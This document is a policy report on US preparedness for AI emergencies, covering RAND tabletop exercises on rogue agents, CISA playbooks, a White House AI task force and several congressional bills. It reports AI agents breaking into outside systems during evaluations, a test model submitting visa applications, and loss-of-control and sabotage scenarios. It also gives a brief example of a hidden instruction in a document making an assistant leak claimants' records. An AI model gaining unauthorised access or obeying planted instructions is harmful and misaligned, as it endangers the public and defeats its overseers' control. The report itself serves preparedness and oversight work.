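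Once players knew they were facing rogue agents, they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area, including equipment the responders would need. Some players wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent and a better understanding of its possible motives. In all four sessions, at least some players argued that the government would need its own AI tools for defence and a plan to keep developing them during an attack.

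Communication was another weak point. Players in one session pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the global telephone and data network, so officials would need separate, trusted channels to reach companies and allies. Players in two sessions agreed that the government needed a plan for messaging the public, but not on what civilians should do. Some thought people might be asked to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment vital to the response. A messaging plan that relied on websites and mobile phones would not work if those networks had failed, so officials would have to prepare another way to reach people.

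Smith and colleagues drew three priorities from the sessions. The government should be able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies. Critical infrastructure should be more resilient, with secure communications and backup systems that operators can restore after a large attack. The government should also have a detailed response plan, including how to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. Players also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

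Hardening water, power and communications has an advantage over the other measures because it would also help against ordinary hackers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, argues more broadly for resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers resilience most urgent for incidents in which people could never regain control. Many of RAND's players doubted that any response could be effective once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn, and thought most of the useful work had to happen before the crisis.

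### Backcasting

Some sessions ended with backcasting, in which players start from the fictional crisis and work out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent it or limit the damage. Ordinary planning instead starts from present capabilities and works toward future needs.

If AI agents took over a fleet of delivery robots, officials trying to shut it down in the second week would fail if the shutdown command ran through software the agents controlled. The robots would need to have a physical switch already. To use it, the government would need an inventory of where the robots were and who operated them, a contact at each company, and an arrangement with any foreign manufacturer. RAND's players raised all these requirements, and officials can work on each one before an emergency.

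Backcasting can also reveal the drawbacks of a proposed remedy. In two sessions, players worried that shutdown switches across many networked products would create security and civil rights problems. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot would be a valuable target for hackers, and citizens might reasonably ask who could use it and when.

The method's weakness is that players already know how the crisis went. They naturally propose whatever would have stopped it, but the next one may unfold differently. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give two examples from other fields. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not prepare for the asymptomatic transmission that made COVID-19 so hard to control. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios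 the government used for national planning in the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing real gaps in preparedness, even when the fictional attack is implausible. For example, an exercise might show that no one in the room knows who can order a data centre to disconnect. Girven, a RAND researcher who has worked on the series, says its goal is to prepare for events rather than predict them. The Center for a New American Security has called for regular exercises, and repeating them would also show whether officials had closed the gaps.

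Tabletop exercises are much worse at showing how well a plan would work. RAND's players had no plan to test, and Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view. Even a plan that succeeded in all four sessions would prove little, since a plan that works only half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all four. The designers also decide what happens after each move, including whether a shutdown order works. RAND planned to give later groups written playbooks or the ability to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those sessions with the original four could show whether such tools improve decisions, provided that the scenario otherwise stays the same, but RAND had already made small changes between the first four runs.

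The choice of players and story also shapes the results. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may take the threat more seriously than other officials would. RAND emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. It withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it is unsurprising that players asked for better attribution. It is more informative that the responses to different culprits were incompatible.

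RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to the website of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The first published report was *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study, covering ten sessions with 119 participants. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, and a central question was whether to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. The difference from the robot scenario suggests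 a government should not build its whole plan around one exercise.

CISA's exercises involved the companies missing from RAND's account. On 13 June 2024 the agency gathered more than 50 AI experts to respond to a simulated cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). CISA said about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries contributed to that exercise and a second one. The agency used the lessons to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). It guides companies in voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what the agency may do with that information.

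The playbook is concrete, but it addresses a narrower problem than RAND's. A company that discovers an attack on its AI system can use it to report the attack, but a voluntary reporting process would be little help to an official trying to stop a rogue system. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, praised CISA for running it and wanted more. He also thought that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve, and that organisers should first identify what each participant needs to know and lacks. The same objection applies to some of RAND's conclusions, such as the broad aim of "international cooperation". A playbook would name the person to call in Beijing and explain how each side could check the other's warning.

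IST held its own exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier AI company, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company took about three months to notice the earliest case, which dated from April. IST's analysts attributed this and similar incidents partly to the absence of real-time monitoring.

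This is better evidence than an exercise alone can provide, although IST was judging its own prediction. The incidents also occurred during tests with some safeguards off, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly a company would notice a similar failure in a product the public uses.

### How much of a plan must be ready

Mengesha and colleagues criticise this kind of planning as too narrow. They found that RAND's outline for a loss-of-control response plan, published in October 2025, covers that threat in detail but does not address others. They propose starting with a varied set of scenarios and asking which government capabilities each would require. Their own set has 28 scenarios, covering loss of control, biological threats, cyberattacks and the use of AI to concentrate power.

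In a pilot, the team rated 13 capabilities, such as mobilising institutions and containing a deployed model. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of having them all (0.9 to the power of 12). A plan with one serious gap still seems worth having, since a partial response could save lives, but the low odds of having all 12 are a good reason to rehearse the whole sequence rather than each piece separately.

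The team also judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities it rated during a crisis. These results are very preliminary, because the researchers rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities they had identified and used at most two ratings for each. They "hold lightly" the pilot's specific ranking.

Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried, so it recommended that governments assign a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. That costs little, would be useful in almost any AI emergency, and doesn't require agreement about which crisis is most likely. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model, so a lead agency would seldom be enough to stop an emergency.

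## The US AI Action Plan and proposals for a lead agency

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration gave several agencies work on AI incidents but put none of them in charge. The plan is a list of policy recommendations that the White House (2025) intended for "near-term execution". Curl, who indexed the plan by agency, counted roughly 125 to 150 actions. Incident response takes up about a page of the plan.

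According to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST and CAISI would work with industry to bring AI into the standards that incident-response teams follow and into their technical equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" they keep packed to take to the site of a breach. CISA would revise its Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that civilian federal agencies follow when hackers get in. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, the new version would require an agency's chief information security officer to coordinate with its chief AI officer, its senior privacy officials and CAISI. Agencies would then update their internal playbooks to match. Homeland Security would also create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, for organisations to exchange warnings. Separately,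 Homeland Security would work with the Defense Department, the intelligence director's office and two White House offices to share information about AI vulnerabilities.

A hidden instruction in an uploaded document could make a benefits agency's AI assistant send claimants' records to a stranger. A security officer following the old playbook might look for a stolen password or faulty software and find neither. Under the revised playbook, the officer would also call the official who knows which files the assistant can open, and CAISI, whose testers might know whether the same trick works on other models.

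The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's incident-response items as preparation for an AI emergency. They would help in an emergency that starts inside a government network. But CISA's playbooks tell agencies how to protect their own systems, so they would give officials little guidance if a private developer lost control of a model. The plan's incident-response items also include neither a trigger nor an emergency order.

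### What agencies had done by December 2026

NIST has made the most visible progress. It helped write the October 2026 practices for companies that run AI agents, and in November it published its road map for updating its incident-response guidance. Both fit the Action Plan's instruction to bring AI into response standards, but the practices are not binding, and the road map, which came sixteen months after the plan, only starts the update.

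CISA published its AI playbook in January 2025, before the Action Plan, so the playbook is not the revision that the White House wanted. That revision was still to come in November 2025, when *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged CISA to involve AI companies and experts in it. It is unclear whether CISA finished the revision in the following year, or whether Homeland Security opened the AI-ISAC.

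On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), and gives the government early access to powerful models. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. In May, Trump postponed signing the order after companies and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed version gives the government at most 30 days with a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the government must consult.

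A thirty-day period before release would be useful if testers found, for example, that a model could break into the software that runs power stations, because officials could warn the utilities before anyone else had the model. It would not help with an accident that happened earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Under such a rule, officials might not yet have known that the model existed.

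### What CNAS wanted added

CNAS called the Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that left open who would carry it out and under what authority. Its analysts were writing for an administration that disliked regulation, and they presented preparedness as a way to protect innovation. They argued that a catastrophe could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, and that a government that handled incidents well would be less likely to panic and overregulate. This is a guess about public opinion, but it gives officials who doubt the worst scenarios a reason to prepare for them.

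The report recommends three capacities. One is situational awareness, which means detecting AI risks early, understanding them and telling the people who need to know. To build it, CNAS recommends making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise and its interagency lead for AI risks, with enough money to do both jobs. It also recommends that Congress protect AI whistleblowers. Companies currently share information with the government voluntarily, but CNAS expects this to become inadequate as transparency becomes more costly for them. It therefore recommends that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, to be ready if voluntary sharing fails. This plan is a response option as the term is used here, although it prepares for a slow failure of cooperation instead of a sudden attack.

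CNAS used "agile policymaking" to mean the ability to change rules quickly as evidence arrives. Under its proposal, OSTP and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress. Officials would write contingency plans for particular risk scenarios so that they could respond faster if one occurred. For example, if testers found that a new model could design pathogens that evade DNA screening, a contingency plan might already contain a draft rule for companies that make DNA to order. Officials could still disagree about whether to issue the rule, but they would have a specific text to debate.

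To help contain the damage from AI incidents, CNAS wanted companies represented in the AI-ISAC, regular tabletop exercises that included companies and non-profits, and discussions with other countries, including adversaries, about responding to incidents in real time. It also proposed a way to review incidents afterwards and learn from them, which the ten earlier recommendations of Wasil and colleagues did not include. A review of a real incident can find gaps that the designers of an exercise did not think to test, but only if the reviewers can obtain the company's records, which a company could refuse to provide under voluntary sharing.

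CNAS recommended that CAISI lead on situational awareness but named no lead for incident response, calling instead for stronger connections among the agencies that would have to work together. An official who received an alarming report would know that CAISI should assess it, but not who should decide what to do next. The working group could decide if its two chairs agreed and its members could meet in time.

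### The Federation of American Scientists' larger center

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, proposes expanding CAISI into a body called CAISI+. It would remain in the Commerce Department but could go directly to the President.

By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments in the President's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of the Council's cabinet-level or deputies' committee, and issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" through the channels that officials use for terrorism. Separate directorates would handle evaluations, emergency response and research. The Federation's design is meant to give a Commerce Department scientist, by law, the access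 that the pandemic office had from inside the White House.

The cost would be far above what CAISI had:

| | Estimate in the Federation's memo |
|---|---|
| CAISI's budget in mid-2025 | $10 million a year |
| CAISI+ operating budget | $67–155 million a year |
| CAISI+ setup cost | $155–275 million |
| CAISI+ technical staff | 80–150 people |
| Initial funding of the UK's equivalent institute | £100 million (about $125 million) |

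The operating budget alone would be about 7 to 15 times CAISI's. The memo also puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. If that ratio comes from the figures in the table, it compares one year's spending with a start-up sum, so the real gap may be smaller.

Much of the money would go on security. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and others use secret data such as nuclear weapons designs, so a government testing centre would be an obvious target for spies. The Federation wants a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by hostile states. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. According to the memo, CAISI+ could not safely hold companies' weights without such a facility and would lose much of its ability to evaluate the most capable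 systems.

The Federation's timetable looks optimistic. It called for full capacity by early 2027 but scheduled construction of the secure facility to begin 12 to 18 months into the project. If the project had started in the summer of 2025, construction would have begun only a few months before the deadline.

The Federation is cautious about legal powers. Its proposal would have OSTP and the White House budget office review existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, and report to Congress where they fall short. Possible additions include guaranteed access to models, oversight of large computing facilities, and a power to demand evidence like that of air crash investigators. Until Congress acted on the report, the director could alert the President but might be unable to make a company hand over its logs.

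### CAISI, Homeland Security or the White House

CAISI is the candidate best qualified to judge what a model can do. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the Federation credits it with rigorous evaluations that earned the trust of both industry and government. But it cannot order companies to do anything, and it has no network of responders. It is also part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department, so it would be poorly placed to direct the Pentagon or the FBI. Giving CAISI enforcement powers could weaken the trust its access depends on, because engineers may speak less freely to someone who can shut down their project. That risk would be worth taking if companies had already stopped cooperating.

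The Department of Homeland Security has experience running emergencies. CISA works with the operators of power, water and telephone networks and can order civilian federal agencies to take urgent security measures, while FEMA coordinates disaster response. CISA had also run the two AI exercises of 2024. But the department has less expertise in frontier models, its power over federal networks does not extend to a private developer's data centre, and its capacity has shrunk. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), which is highly critical of the administration, reports that the administration removed from key parts of the department more than 1,300 people involved in preventing and responding to threats. That figure comes from a discussion of terrorism and gives little indication of how many of them would have worked on AI.

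A White House office can bring departments together and get a decision from the President within hours, but it depends on his interest, as the fate of the pandemic office showed. CNAS would require its proposed working group to report regularly to Congress, which would help a little because members would notice if the reports stopped.

These strengths suggest dividing the work, with CAISI assessing the model, CISA coordinating the protection of networks, and a White House official settling disputes. The Action Plan already points toward CAISI's role by having security officers consult it when they use CISA's playbooks. The division works only if a written rule specifies who decides when the three disagree. Several 2026 bills would give new emergency powers to either Commerce or Homeland Security, which would favor that department as the lead agency.

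Any lead agency would have trouble hiring experts quickly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the government's fastest hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One programme lets the government share the cost of borrowed staff but excludes people from for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts. Temporary consultants can come from those companies but are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. A third route allows a wider range of work but lacks the cost sharing that might make government pay acceptable to experts. Security clearances are another obstacle. The breach of Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, so a lead agency would need to sign up and clear its outside experts long before such an event.

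### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 President Trump chose the White House route, at least for a while. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding", which leaves the government without a legal remedy if a company breaks it. Auditors might catch a weak safeguard before it failed, but the accord's reported terms don't cover what officials would do after a failure.

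Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, who had been Director of National Intelligence since August and had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force is to put the accord into practice and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has also pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Financial regulators rely heavily on supervision before anything goes wrong, but they can also freeze trading or close a bank when something does. Neither the accord nor an industry body would give Clayton an equivalent power over an AI system.

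The White House released little detail about the Force, so the best evidence of its mandate is the charter that journalists obtained. *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, from the Croatian news site N1, summarises Politico's account of the charter. The Force must identify ways to help government and the private sector prepare for and respond to threats to the country. Its scope includes emergency services, energy, transport, finance and agriculture, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force will examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

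The Force's role in emergency planning is therefore limited to making recommendations. Published accounts of its charter mention no contingency plan, trigger or tabletop exercise, and no power to issue emergency orders. Under the charter, the Force is also meant to consider the consequences of regulating too much.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its most concrete project is a system through which AI companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and one of the Force's three vice chairs, will build it. The Force will also study whether the law should require such reports. In the meantime, its leaders told companies that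 "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Their first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The Force proposed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models.

Such a reporting system would get companies to tell the government sooner, but for now their warnings depend on their fear of displeasing the President. That fear may work well on firms that want federal contracts, but less well on a firm that thinks a report could stop a product launch.

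The Force has an operational gap because CISA is not a member. The National Security Agency and the health department have seats, and the Force will consult Homeland Security on its recommendations. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted CISA's absence the day after the announcement. CISA was still absent four weeks later, when *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the Force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators. During an attack, those operators would have to disconnect equipment or run it by hand, and many of them already know whom to call at CISA.

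On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include coordinating criminal and civil cases and recommending enforcement priorities. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, so it could help identify an attacker. Otherwise, its role is to prosecute people who misuse AI, and none of its six listed tasks involves stopping a system that is still running.

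The Force's 120-day term ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from its first meeting. By early December, less than half of it had passed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the term or move the Force's functions to another agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and the deadline falls weeks after her party takes control of both houses. If Wiles moved the functions, the administration would have to choose a more permanent home for them, perhaps at Commerce or Homeland Security. If she did neither, Michael and the other leaders would return to their main jobs in February, and companies might still be sending warnings to a reporting system with nobody assigned to read them.

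## Bills in Congress that order agencies to plan

Since 2022, members of Congress have proposed several laws that would make federal agencies prepare for catastrophes, including those an AI system might cause. A law is harder to drop than a temporary task force. The five measures below mainly require a plan, a study, an office or a committee, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would let officials order a company to stop a system.

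| Measure | Sponsors | Main duty | Deadline | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Portman, Peters | Assess catastrophic risks, write a strategy for surviving them and rehearse it | Assessment by 23 December 2023, then every ten years; none for the strategy | Law since 23 December 2022 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney and four others | Set up an office to review AI models and study new risks | Office within 180 days of enactment; first study within three years | Died with the 118th Congress in January 2025 |
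| AI Futures Steering Committee (S. 2604, then section 1535) | Rounds | Form a Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 | Law since 18 December 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Would run from enactment | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| Harrigan amendment | Harrigan | Run exercises, write response plans and study a secure government AI project | First report within 180 days of enactment | Filed for the House defence bill in June 2026 |

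Both measures that became law were part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced this bill in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions AI only as a technology that people might abuse. The definitions in the U.S. Code cover "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", along with pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, but do not name AI. Because they include accidental threats, they cover a system that escapes its developer's control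 as well as one that a terrorist uses.

The senators originally wanted the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. A White House representative and a FEMA official would have co-chaired it, and it would have checked whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate for each risk. The enacted law drops both the committee and the check, and leaves the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the work with other departments. The Director of National Intelligence was on the original list of members but is not on the final list, although the intelligence agencies might well be the first to learn that a foreign state had stolen an AI model.

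The law required an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of each catastrophe's likelihood and severity. The assessment also had to forecast whether the danger would rise or fall over the next decade and recommend legislation. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the research to a centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND (2024) treated AI as one of six threats, so the law covered AI in practice. Congress had set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the department's report. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a RAND newsletter, announced the research on 31 October 2024, ten months after that deadline.

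The law requires an assessment only every ten years, and the next is due in December 2033. That interval suits supervolcanoes, which change slowly, but it leaves more than seven years between the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the next required assessment of AI.

The second half of the act is closer to emergency planning. Homeland Security must add an annex to each of the government's main interagency response plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The strategy must assume that several layers of critical infrastructure are down, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help. These conditions are close to those in the second week of RAND's robot exercise. Like the measures RAND's players were looking for, the annexes would be useful regardless of who or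 what caused the disaster.

But the law sets no date for the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts until the department finishes the annex. It is unclear whether it has. The act also gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating and helping to prepare the assessments and reports, so an official who wanted to disconnect a data centre would need authority from another law.

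### Senator Romney's review office

Senator Mitt Romney introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on 19 December with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill grew out of a framework that he and his colleagues had published earlier that year. It called for recurring studies and an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It went further than planning, since the office could have prohibited the release of a dangerous model.

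The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that were general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology or cyber operations. A developer would have notified the office before releasing such a model and sent it the results of a standard evaluation. The office would then have had 90 days for a review and five more to tell the developer the outcome. If the office prohibited the release, the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, either of which could have taken up to 90 more days.

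The evaluation would have measured how much easier it was to create a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with a model than without it. The bill would have barred the office from requiring this evaluation for any other risk. The mandatory evaluation would therefore not have covered a test result showing that a model deceived its overseers, unless the result affected one of the five listed threats. Such a result would instead have belonged in a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", which the office would have conducted at least every two years, starting within three years of enactment.

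The power to prohibit also applied only when a developer gave outsiders access to the model, so it would not have covered an accident during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

The office would have been better staffed for emergencies than most of the alternatives. Eight agencies, including CISA, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. Its head could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules, which might have avoided some of the months-long delays that the Institute for Law & AI found in federal hiring. The staff would have known the models and whom to call in their home agencies, but the bill's provisions on the office did not require it to write a contingency plan.

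The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records no later action. That Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate. Because senators had so little time to consider the bill, its failure is weak evidence that they opposed it.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

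Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Defense Department. The bill did not advance after he introduced it, according to congress.wiki (2025). But in December, House and Senate negotiators put a version of it into the defence authorisation for fiscal 2026, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The authorisation became law on 18 December.

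The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), kept most of Rounds's design. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The deadlines are also the same. The Pentagon had to form the committee by 1 April 2026 and must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and make the unclassified part public. The committee's legal mandate expires at the end of 2027.

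The enacted version changed the committee's job. Rounds had defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and wanted a strategy for adopting it, including new ways to pay for it, such as loans and purchase commitments. The enacted version drops the definition and the financing ideas, and covers systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, whether or not they are general. It adds meetings at least every three months, a policy on reducing risks, and an assessment of whether commanders could override an AI system they were using.

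The committee's duties leave two gaps in emergency planning. The duties cover AI that the armed forces use and AI that an adversary might use against them, but not a loss of control at an American company. The law also requires the committee to develop options for defending against hostile AI, but does not require it to write a playbook or hold a tabletop exercise. All its named members work in the Pentagon, so nobody from CISA or CAISI has a seat.

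The under secretary for research, Emil Michael, is a member of the committee by law and is also building the Super Intelligence Force's early-warning system for AI companies. The committee's report is due twelve days before the Force's term ends, so its findings could inform the decision about what should replace the Force.

The committee has produced little in public so far, and none of its findings were due by early December 2026. In March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called it "nascent", and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. The article covered a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who wanted the committee to study China's leading AI figures and security practices, and how someone might sabotage a frontier model. Sabotage is relevant to an AI emergency, but Banks was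 mostly interested in competition with China. With a mandate this broad, the committee could easily spend three or four meetings on that competition alone, and the law requires only about three before the report is due.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. The bill would set up an AI testing programme in the Energy Department. The programme would use its test results to recommend containment measures and contingency plans. It would also prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seemed likely to arrive. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option.

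In 2024, Wasil and colleagues expected the government to consider nationalisation in the days after an emergency had begun. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials would instead analyse the option beforehand and Congress would have their analysis on file. That would save time, because taking over a company raises questions about compensation, staff and security that are hard to answer well in a few days. But the government would be publicly preparing to seize companies whose cooperation it needs for testing.

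The summer's incidents revived the bill's prospects. In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that rogue agents breaking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that industry-led tests were not enough. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described the letter as one of several bipartisan efforts that followed public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. He noted that Congress now tends to work across party lines mainly in a crisis.

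House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and said Congress should not smother American innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and even a bill with sponsors from both parties needs Senate leaders to give it floor time. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

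### The Harrigan amendment

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the most detailed planning mandate of the five. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), filed in June 2026, would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence authorisation for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would be responsible for the work. The Energy Department would serve mainly as a model, since the amendment suggests borrowing from its rules for nuclear secrets to keep the most dangerous AI systems from spreading.

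The initiative would run classified and unclassified wargames and tabletop exercises about acute crises that advanced AI might cause. It would then write preparedness plans for those crises, describing how the department would work with AI developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and other officials. It would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers, personnel and outside relationships that would stop it from carrying out the plans. RAND took its players through a similar sequence, but the initiative's staff would have to continue the work after the exercise. Within a year of enactment, the Pentagon would need a plan for adding the findings to its regular contingency plans for military operations.

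Another clause would require a study of whether the Defense Department should build artificial general intelligence in a single highly secure project. The study would cover the chain of command, the size and site of the project, protection against spies, and "contingency and emergency response plans". Those plans would be necessary, since a loss of control could then begin in a government laboratory. The department would also have a conflict of interest, because running the project would give it strong reasons to treat an early warning as a technical problem, as managers did in the 2024 loss-of-control scenario. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to disagree. The study could consider an independent office with the right to inspect the project, which would reduce that danger.

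Harrigan's text also has stricter follow-up requirements than the others. The Pentagon would have to send Congress an initial report within 180 days and another every year. The chief digital and AI officer would set measurable benchmarks for each duty, and the later reports would have to explain any that the office missed. A separate yearly report would list the number of posts in the office and the number filled.

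The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members can debate, so filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. Provisions in the House bill, including adopted amendments, often change or disappear in negotiations with the Senate.

### Is the defence bill what makes the difference?

Two of the five measures became law as part of a defence bill, and the standalone Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills did not pass. Five cases are too few to show that being part of a defence bill helps a measure pass, and most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject. The histories of the two that became law are better evidence, because each began as a separate bill.

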